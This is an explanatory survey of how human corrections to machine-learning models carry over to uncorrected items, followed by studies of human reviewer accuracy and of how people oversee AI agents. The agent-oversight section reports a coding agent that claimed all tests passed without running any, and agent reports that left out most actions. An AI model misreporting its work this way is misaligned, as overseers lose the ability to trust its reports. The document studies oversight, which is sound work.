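A correction can change one answer or thousands. In the example of the 10,000 predictions, 900 correct answers relied on a shortcut. An expert who saw one of them and got the model to stop using the shortcut would have improved the other 899. A correction's carry-over is its effect on items that nobody corrected. Researchers usually measure it as the change in accuracy on a separate set of test items, and it can be zero or negative.

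To judge whether carry-over saves work, a team also needs to know how long the corrections took and what experts would have achieved by spending that time on ordinary labels, but few experiments report both.

### Fixing a single answer

Some corrections affect only the prediction being corrected. In the Manual Correction System, a person edited a sentence of GPT-3's reasoning and GPT-3 answered that question again. Its parameters stayed the same, so it could make the same mistake on the next question. Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model also changes only one prediction. If the model misjudges wing shape in 300 photographs, the expert has to make 300 corrections. This kind of correction may be enough for a hospital that needs the right diagnosis for one patient, and it cannot make any other prediction worse.

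### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

CAIPI, the method by Teso and Kersting, turns a corrected explanation into new training items:

1. The program selects an item and shows the reviewer the prediction and its LIME highlights.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the highlights are not, the reviewer marks the highlighted parts that are irrelevant.
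3. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the item and changes that part in every copy, for example by filling it with random values.
4. The copies keep the original label. The program adds them to the training set and retrains the model.

A made-up version of the husky example shows why this takes many corrections. Suppose the training set has 100 wolves, all on snow, and 100 huskies, all on grass. A reviewer marks the snow as irrelevant in one wolf picture, and the program makes three copies with other backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the background still gets 200 of the 203 pictures right, so training on the three it gets wrong would do little to change it. If the reviewer corrects all 100 wolf pictures, the same classifier gets only 200 of 500 right.

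Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a grey patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade revealed the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections was 48% accurate on the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture, with a randomly shaded patch, raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%.

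The corrections carried over to uncorrected test pictures, but a program had corrected all of the roughly 60,000 training pictures. At ten seconds per picture, a person would need about 167 hours to do the same. The experiment therefore shows that the copies can remove a shortcut, but not that they save effort.

How far a correction carries also depends on the model. In another test, pictures followed two rules at once, so labels alone did not identify the intended one. Corrections moved one type of classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another, which kept using both. The first classifier's training method favoured solutions that use few features, which encouraged dropping one of the rules.

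The user study measured trust rather than how far a correction carries. Seventeen undergraduates watched a simulated system learn to classify tiny black-and-white pictures in three sessions. The sessions used the same pictures, predictions and labels, and differed only in the explanations. The table shows how many students answered yes to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations that reached the correct rule | Explanations that never did |
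|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more pictures? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Explanations strongly affected what students believed about identical predictions. But the students didn't correct anything, so the study doesn't show how well people would do CAIPI's second step.

### Penalising the model for using a marked part

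Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the training objective instead of the data. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters to minimise a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to correct answers. Ross and colleagues added a penalty for sensitivity to the parts of the input that a reviewer has marked:

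loss = −Σ log P(correct answer) + λ₁ · Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

A is 1 for a marked part of the input and 0 for any other part. The gradient g measures how fast the sum of the model's log probabilities changes when that part changes slightly. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

Suppose a simple model scores pictures on two features, a wolf-like snout and snow. Both equal 1 in every training picture of a wolf and −1 in every training picture of a husky. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of "wolf". All three versions below give the right answer a probability of 98% on every training picture, so they fit the labels equally well. The third column shows the penalty, before multiplying by λ₁, for one picture in which a reviewer has marked the snow.

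| Weight on snout | Weight on snow | Penalty | Probability of "wolf" for a husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14.9 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

One marked picture is enough here to favour the last version, because the model uses the same weight for snow in every picture. A neural network usually needs more than one, because it could become insensitive to snow in the marked pictures and stay sensitive to it elsewhere.

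Ross and colleagues measured how many corrections a network needed, using small coloured pictures that followed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without corrections, networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the training set, the network used the top-row rule instead. The network processed pictures in batches of 256 and was adjusted after each batch. Fifty marked pictures were enough if some of them appeared in every batch. With random batches, about half would contain none of the 50, and the network could drift back towards the corner rule. A team with few corrections can get more from them by repeating them often during training.

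λ₁ is hard to set because developers usually choose such values by testing on held-out data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, models that use it score better. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms of the loss about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the model doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient penalty with CAIPI's copies on pictures of digits and clothing with grey patches. The table shows test accuracy when stored corrections marked all or only part of the patch in every training picture.

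| | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Copies, whole patch marked | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Copies, part of patch marked | 85.6% | 61.7% |
| Gradient penalty, whole patch marked | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Gradient penalty, part of patch marked | 98.5% | 82.5% |

When the marks were complete, networks trained with either method did about as well as one trained on pictures without patches. The copies lost most of their benefit when the marks were partial, because each copy still contained some of the patch. Friedrich and colleagues also reduced the number of corrected pictures and found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen, while the copies needed considerably more. Both methods also repaired networks that had already learned the shortcut, which is useful because reviewers often find a fault only after training.

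### Testing whether the right rule carried over

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. Their main tests used small training sets with no planted shortcut, so there was little for a penalty to remove. Penalizing a network for using the background also doesn't show it which part of the foreground matters.

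Their own method uses marks on the relevant part of a picture. It alternates between ordinary training on labels and a second stage that adjusts one layer so that the network's internal features for the whole picture resemble its features for the marked part alone. To measure how far a correction carries without relying on highlights, they tested networks on new pictures that followed the same rule but had little else in common with the old ones. Networks that had learned to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads had to classify plain triangles and circles. The table shows average accuracy over 30 networks, where guessing would give 50%.

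| Training pictures | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Marked relevant parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Tao and Shokri cite market prices of 1.2 cents for labelling a picture and 3.6 cents for drawing a box on it as an explanation. A picture with both costs 4.8 cents, so explanations save money only if they reduce the number of pictures needed more than fourfold. In the table, 100 pictures with labels and explanations ($4.80) gave better results than 500 with labels alone ($6.00). The researchers report reductions of three to ten times. With a threefold reduction, labels alone would be cheaper.

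They also point out that if people know where a shortcut is, removing it from the data may be simpler. In the clothing pictures, one instruction to erase the corner patches would replace 60,000 separate marks. This works only if a program can find the shortcut in every item.

### Reusing a correction on similar cases

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reuse experts' corrections to concept bottleneck models. The concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M) saves each corrected item's internal features with the expert's concept values. When a new item arrives, CB2M finds the most similar stored mistake. If the distance between them is below a threshold, it copies the stored values to the new item and recalculates the answer. CB2M sets the threshold as high as it can without lowering accuracy on the training data.

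Steinmann and colleagues tested this on identifying bird species and on telling whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One digit test had very few 9s in training, another had colours that acted as a shortcut, and a third switched from handwriting to photographs of house numbers. The table compares the memory with fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the same stored corrections. The share of matched images is estimated from the accuracy figures.

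| Test images | Matched | Accuracy on matched, before and after | All, uncorrected | All, memory | All, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 5% | 5% → 89% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few 9s | 4% | 23% → 94% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, colour shortcut | 10% | 20% → 86% | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |
| House numbers | 30% | 40% → 61% | 51.0% | 57.3% | not reported |

The memory was highly accurate on the images it matched, but in the first three tests it matched at most a tenth of the images. Fine-tuning reached more images and gave better results on the birds and the coloured digits. The bird test also favoured the memory, because the test images were blurred or otherwise altered versions of photographs that already had stored corrections. It measured whether the program could recognise a photograph it had seen before, which is much easier than recognising another bird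 with the same problem.

A memory has practical advantages over fine-tuning. A correction takes effect as soon as someone adds it, and an expert can look through the memory and delete entries that turn out to be wrong.

Stored mistakes can also help choose the next items for review. Steinmann and colleagues ranked items by their similarity to past mistakes and compared this with ranking by the model's confidence. On the digits with a colour shortcut, similarity to past mistakes separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.66 for confidence. On birds with a planted shortcut, the figures were 0.85 and 0.77. In the two tests without a planted shortcut, the methods performed about equally well. In the shortcut tests, the program had a few images without the shortcut, so its memory could include mistakes that the shortcut had caused.

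Language models can reuse written feedback without retraining. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) use a model that processes images and text to judge whether roads, building sites and warehouses in photographs comply with safety rules. Their program stores a reviewer's explanation of a mistake with a numerical summary of the image. For a new image, it retrieves the feedback from the most similar past case and adds it to the model's instructions. If the model's answer is still uncertain, a person reviews the image. The program keeps new feedback only if the model's answers on earlier cases remain stable.

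This check limits the damage a bad explanation can do, though it could also reject a good one that exposes mistakes in earlier answers. Ng and colleagues report saving over 65% of the labelling. That figure is the share of training items the model labelled itself, so it doesn't measure how far the written feedback carried.

### One sentence for thousands of items

A reviewer who can state a reason as a rule doesn't have to wait for similar items to arrive. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built a system called BabbleLabble that applies such rules to unlabelled text. In one task, annotators decided whether a sentence implied that two people were married. A typical explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." The system used it in four steps:

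1. A program translates the sentence into every labelling rule it could mean. "Right before", for example, could mean immediately before or to the right.
2. It discards rules that give the wrong label to the annotator's own example, label every item the same way or duplicate another rule.
3. It applies the remaining rules to thousands of unlabelled sentences. Where rules conflict, it gives more weight to those that tend to agree with the others.
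4. It trains a classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier can pick up useful phrases that no annotator mentioned.

Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The table compares the classifiers' F1 scores for finding the relationships.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
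| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | just over 1,000 |
| Enzymes that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | just over 150 |

An explanation took twice as long as a label, so explanations were about 2.5 times faster for proteins and at least 50 times faster for married couples. Hancock and colleagues report 5 to 100 times faster because they compare the number of explanations with the number of labels, without allowing for the time each takes. Only 8% of the news sentences described a married couple, so 60 labeled sentences would include about five that did.

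The comparison leaves out some of the human work. Both methods used between 773 and 2,796 labelled sentences to choose training settings. For the disease task, someone took rules that programmers had already written and translated them into English, so the result shows how well good rules work but not how quickly reviewers can think of them. With enough labels, ordinary training did better, because true labels are more accurate than labels from rules. On the news sentences, it reached an F1 score of 55.0 with 10,000 labels.

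In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe a model's fault instead of the reason for a label. Their system shows a user pictures from one class that a classifier labeled correctly and incorrectly. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A second model, CLIP, scores how well each picture matches the user's phrase, and the system uses these scores to split the class into pictures that match and pictures that don't. The user can try other phrases until the split separates most of the errors from the correct predictions.

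The system then makes the same split in the training data and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, it has a low loss on waterbirds over water and a high loss on those in forests. Retraining then minimises the forest group's loss, so the classifier has to use cues that work there too.

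Twenty-six people without expert training used the system for an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table shows accuracy on all pictures and on the group that the classifier handled worst.

| | Birds, worst group | Birds, all | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| With users' phrases | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
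| With a shortcut label on every picture | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On hair colour, a few words gave most of the improvement that came from labelling the shortcut on every picture. On birds, the phrases raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points but lowered overall accuracy by 12, so they would have done more harm than good wherever the mix of pictures stayed the same. The figures for users are also somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used each person's phrase that gave the highest worst-group accuracy.

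The researchers also used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 shortcuts. For example, the classifier missed sliding doors on cars because most sliding doors in its training photographs were inside buildings. After retraining, average accuracy on the difficult pictures rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. One phrase can therefore correct for a shortcut across a whole class of pictures, but the retrained classifier still got most of the difficult pictures wrong.

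### Reviewing patterns instead of predictions

A program can search for possible shortcuts so that a person only has to judge the ones it finds. SPIRE, the method in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021), hides one kind of object in photographs and measures how often the model's prediction about another kind changes. When it hid the people in photographs of tennis rackets, the prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. The model detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them.

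SPIRE found 29 pairs of objects, out of about 2,700 in a public photograph collection, for which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these patterns could be legitimate, so an expert would have to judge them, but only those 29. However, the method depends on a lot of earlier human work, because people had already outlined the objects in the photographs.

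SPIRE removes a shortcut by adding edited photographs until the two objects occur independently. The table shows Plumb and colleagues' example for a training set of 200 photographs, where 90% of the photographs with a person also contain a racket.

| Photographs with | Original | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

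SPIRE hides objects by covering them with grey boxes, so it matters which objects it hides. If it hid only people in photographs with rackets, every grey box would appear next to a racket, and the model could learn that grey boxes mean rackets. SPIRE avoids this by hiding rackets just as often.

Repairing all 29 patterns raised the average score on evenly balanced photographs only from 46.2 to 47.3 out of 100, and lowered the score on the original mix from 64.1 to 63.7. In a separate test, the model recognised runways by the aeroplanes on them, and repairing that one shortcut raised the balanced score from 48.9 to 83.2. How far a correction carries therefore depends heavily on how much the model relied on the shortcut.

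Ross and colleagues proposed a way to find alternative models when nobody has outlined or marked any part of the inputs. Their program trains a model, records which parts of each input it was most sensitive to, and trains another with a penalty for sensitivity to those parts. After a few rounds, an expert compares the models' explanations and picks the model with the best ones. On images of digits with grey patches, the second model was as accurate as one trained without patches. Because the program makes the models differ, cases on which they disagree would be good candidates for review.

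### Teaching reasons to language models

Developers of current language models want to know whether teaching a model a general reason changes its behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older versions of Claude at Anthropic, its developer. They trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas. The model then almost never misbehaved in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though it had practised only advising others. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

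Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test score, but the model did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. A team that measured only the test score would have concluded that the narrow training worked. Like those audits, Tao and Shokri's triangles and circles show whether a model has learned the intended rule or only how to handle familiar examples.

These experiments measured the effect of whole training sets, so they don't show how much one expert's explanation would achieve. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Teaching reasons seems a promising way to make corrections carry further, but developers can't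 assume that it will work without testing the model in situations its training didn't cover.

### When the highlights improve but the model doesn't

Training on corrected explanations can change the explanation more than the model. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly explanations highlighted the grey patch in the digit pictures. The gradient penalty reduced the score from 23 to 0 for the type of explanation used in training, but only from 39 to 13 and from 60 to 32 for two other types. A reviewer who checked the repaired model with the original type would see no highlighting on the patch, even though the other two types still highlighted it.

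They saw a similar pattern in photographs of skin lesions, some of which had coloured patches beside the lesion. A version of the penalty based on Grad-CAM heat maps cut the score for those maps from 35 to 1, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Neither result is enough to tell whether the model still used the patches. A more direct test would be to hide the patches and count how many predictions change, as SPIRE does with objects. In one photograph from Plumb and colleagues, the highlights suggest that the model ignores the person, but it stops detecting the racket once the person is removed.

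An improvement in accuracy can also be misleading. One of the methods Friedrich and colleagues compared raised accuracy on the digits by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones, so the content of the corrections evidently made almost no difference. With the gradient penalty, correct marks raised accuracy by 19.9 points and arbitrary ones by only 3.3. Any experiment on carry-over should include arbitrary corrections as a control, since extra training or a change in the loss can raise accuracy by itself.

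A model that stops using one shortcut may switch to another. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the highlights pointed to the dark corners of the images, a possible shortcut they hadn't known about. Marking only what is irrelevant leaves the model free to use anything else, but it isn't enough to mark only what is relevant, because the model can attend to the right area and still use the shortcut. On the clothing pictures, a method that rewarded attention to the relevant area left accuracy at 58.2%, practically the same as with no correction. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of mark.

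A wrong correction carries as far as a right one. One BabbleLabble annotator explained that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. The program translated the rule correctly, but the rule's labels were right only 13.6% of the time. The same rule applied to the second person's name was right 66.2% of the time. The filters can't catch this kind of mistake because the rule gives the right label to the example it came from.

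A faulty correction does more harm when the predictions it replaces were mostly right. In the bird test, CB2M's copied corrections gave the right species 89% of the time on photographs where the model alone was right 5% of the time. Equally accurate corrections would have lowered accuracy on photographs that the model already classified correctly 95% of the time. An expert can check for this harm by reviewing a random sample of the predictions that a correction changed. If a rule changes 2,000 predictions and 20 of 50 randomly chosen changes made the prediction worse, the rule has probably worsened about 800 predictions, and the expert can withdraw it before it changes more.

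## Experiments with human reviewers

Human reviewers make mistakes, but estimates of what a correction is worth usually assume that the reviewer is right. How many mistakes reviewers make depends on which items they get, what the screen shows beside each item and how long they have been working. The user test of CAIPI measured students' trust, and the user test of Clarify measured how well people described a fault. Other experiments have measured how often reviewers judge individual outputs correctly.

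### Labelling with the model's reasons on screen

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested active learning with human participants. They paid 36 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge from census profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The program chose the profiles by uncertainty sampling and retrained a simple classifier after each answer.

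Twelve workers saw only the profile, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw both plus a bar chart of the five features that had influenced the prediction most. Every worker labelled 20 profiles for an early model, which had started from two labelled examples, and 20 for a late model, which had learned from 200 correct labels. Half the workers started with the late model, so tiredness can't explain differences between the two models.

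| Model and display | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Gain in points | Workers agreed with model | Workers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, profile only | 67.0% | 13.7 | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early, prediction | 64.2% | 11.7 | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early, prediction and explanation | 64.0% | 11.8 | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late, profile only | 80.4% | 0.1 | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late, prediction | 80.8% | 0.2 | 55.8% | 58.8% |
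| Late, prediction and explanation | 80.3% | −0.2 | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Explanations did not improve the trained model at either stage. The program didn't train on what workers said about the explanations, so the explanations could have helped only by improving the labels. The result therefore isn't evidence against methods that use workers' corrections to explanations, like CAIPI's copies or the gradient penalty.

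Workers' accuracy fell from an average of 64% with the early model to 56% with the late one. People also found it harder to label the profiles for which the late model's predictions were uncertain. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, matched the census only 75% of the time. In a real project, the late model would have been trained on labels only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

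Adding explanations to the predictions helped workers who had scored high on 20 practice profiles to label correctly, but made those who had scored low more likely to accept wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues had expected the less knowledgeable workers to benefit more.

This evidence is fairly weak. Each row of the table covers 240 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two displays is at least 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the differences in workers' accuracy. Splitting 12 people by practice score leaves about six in each group, and the researchers tested many such interactions, some of which would look significant by chance. If the effect is real, it is encouraging for expert review, but even the high scorers were lay people who had just learned the task.

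In 81 of 258 comments on explanations, workers asked for a feature to count for more or less. In only 28 did they ask the model to drop a feature, add one or reverse a feature's effect. Of these requests, CAIPI can use only those to drop a feature. Workers also rated explanations higher when the prediction was right, but the ratings didn't help to identify wrong predictions that workers had accepted.

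Explanations helped people judge how far training had progressed. Workers who saw them rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late one at 2.99. Such ratings could help a team decide when to stop labelling, although testing the model on a random sample would be more direct.

### Sending people what the AI is unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a review queue at Google DeepMind for deciding whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers instead used the majority vote of several online workers.

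| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One worker, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with workers judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The queue contained 280 sentences. The AI was right on about 169 of them (60.5%) and the workers on about 200 (71.3%). Those roughly 30 extra correct answers account for the rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. That increase slightly overstates the benefit of review, because the researchers picked the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the increase.

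The AI also made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences it kept, more than the 111 it made on those it passed to reviewers, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the AI's output to find out which parts led people to over-rely on it. Over-reliance here means doing worse than unassisted workers on sentences the AI got wrong.

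- Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, workers scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.
- Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but workers did significantly worse than without help where it was wrong.
- A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning.
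- Search results alone, or two opposing arguments, made no clear difference in either case.

Reviewers' overall accuracy on the sentences the AI was unsure about improved only when they saw quotations with search results, rising to 73.3%. Without assistance, it was 69.3% according to one of the paper's charts, but about 67% according to its separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong.

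Practice may explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The workers who saw evidence came from the same pool as the earlier unassisted workers, and many had done the task before. In a later round, unassisted workers averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer clearly helped workers. In that round, showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. A team that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have experience.

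The most useful display can also vary from item to item. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) trained a program to choose which explanations to show each player in a quiz game. Players who saw the selected explanations did better than players who saw all of them, both among 20 quiz enthusiasts and among 20 online workers. Both groups were small, and answering quiz questions quickly is quite different from auditing an AI's answers.

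### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as opening web pages and running code, and leaves a record of them called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, it couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

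The second study compared three summaries of the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

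For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are derived from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
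| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display because participants raised two fewer false alarms. They found no more errors than with the old display. With the old display, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. This difference disappeared with the new display, though 12 participants are too few to measure the difference precisely. It possibly disappeared because the researchers based the list on the agent's own account, so the list showed a green tick even when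 the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

Reading only the agent's final report is even riskier. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of their actions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it never ran any.

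*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they checked a coding agent's work from what evidence they looked for and whether they fixed the fault. People can rate their own checking highly and still miss the fault. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent in a controlled study stayed confident while missing silent faults, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal them.

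People may oversee an agent better by setting limits before it starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits and made plans before the agent started.

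### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people affected.

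Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the extra misses mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from other items changes little. A simple model shows why. Suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score. Correct items average 0, wrong items average d, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of items is wrong, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting items that score above

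d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

With d = 2 and half the items wrong, the threshold is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of errors and rejects 16% of correct items. If only 10% are wrong, the threshold rises to 2.1. The reviewer then rejects only 2% of correct items, and total mistakes fall from 16% to 7% of items, but the reviewer misses 54% of errors. If missing an error does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises harm goes back to 1.

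*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this made-up example. Students looked for cancerous cells in microscope images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

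Voting can do much more harm when errors are harder to see. If three reviewers each independently catch 30% of errors, a majority vote catches only 22%. Flagging an item whenever any reviewer objects would catch 66%, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Feedback can reduce or increase how often reviewers miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people missed more of these targets when they were told after each item whether they were right. The feedback repeatedly showed them that most items contained no target. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work and gave feedback only on those. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Reviewers missed fewer of these cells when the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells rose from 20% to 50%. They also missed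 fewer when asked for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Other remedies have been less successful. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

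Known errors also take up review time. Suppose 2 in every 100 real items are wrong and reviewers catch half of them. Adding 25 known errors to each 100 items takes 25% more time. If this raises the catch rate to 70%, reviewers catch 1.4 real errors instead of 1. If they spent the extra time on 25 more real items instead, they would catch 1.25. In this example, the known errors are worth adding only if they raise the catch rate from 50% to more than 62.5%, unless the team also needs them to measure how well reviewers perform.

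How a team selects items also determines how common errors are in its queue. In the 10,000-prediction example, 30% of the unsure items are wrong, compared with 3.9% of a random sample. The same reviewer may catch a smaller share of the errors in the random sample, and an audit based on that sample would then overstate the system's accuracy.

### Attention during a long session

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped after the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises later research in which detection also fell as signals became rarer and the watch got longer. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older experiments used brief signals. Reviewers can look at a scan or an AI's answer for as long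 as they need, so the decline may be smaller.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

There is little direct evidence on how much time people spend checking AI output. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged with a coding assistant's work as the task went on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to argue that sending people too many items can reduce safety, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the review queue.

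A team can limit the damage from reviewer fatigue by putting the most important items early in a session. A random order is better for an audit. In the stratified audit of the 10,000 predictions, each confident item reviewed represents about 68 others. If tired reviewers check the confident items last and miss one error among them, the estimated error rate falls by 0.7 percentage points.

### A reviewer who catches 70% of errors

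Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a queue and changes 10% of the correct predictions. The next table applies these rates to 200 reviews in the 10,000-prediction example, assuming every prediction is a yes or no.

| | 200 unsure items | 200 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the queue | 60 | 7.8 |
| Errors corrected | 42 | 5.5 |
| Correct predictions made wrong | 14 | 19.2 |
| Net change in correct predictions | +28 | −13.8 |
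| Share of items the reviewer marks wrong | 28% | 12.3% |

Reviewing the items with uncertain predictions still helps, but less than half as much as with a perfect reviewer. Acting on the reviews of the random sample would make the predictions worse. At these rates, a review improves a prediction on average only if the prediction has more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

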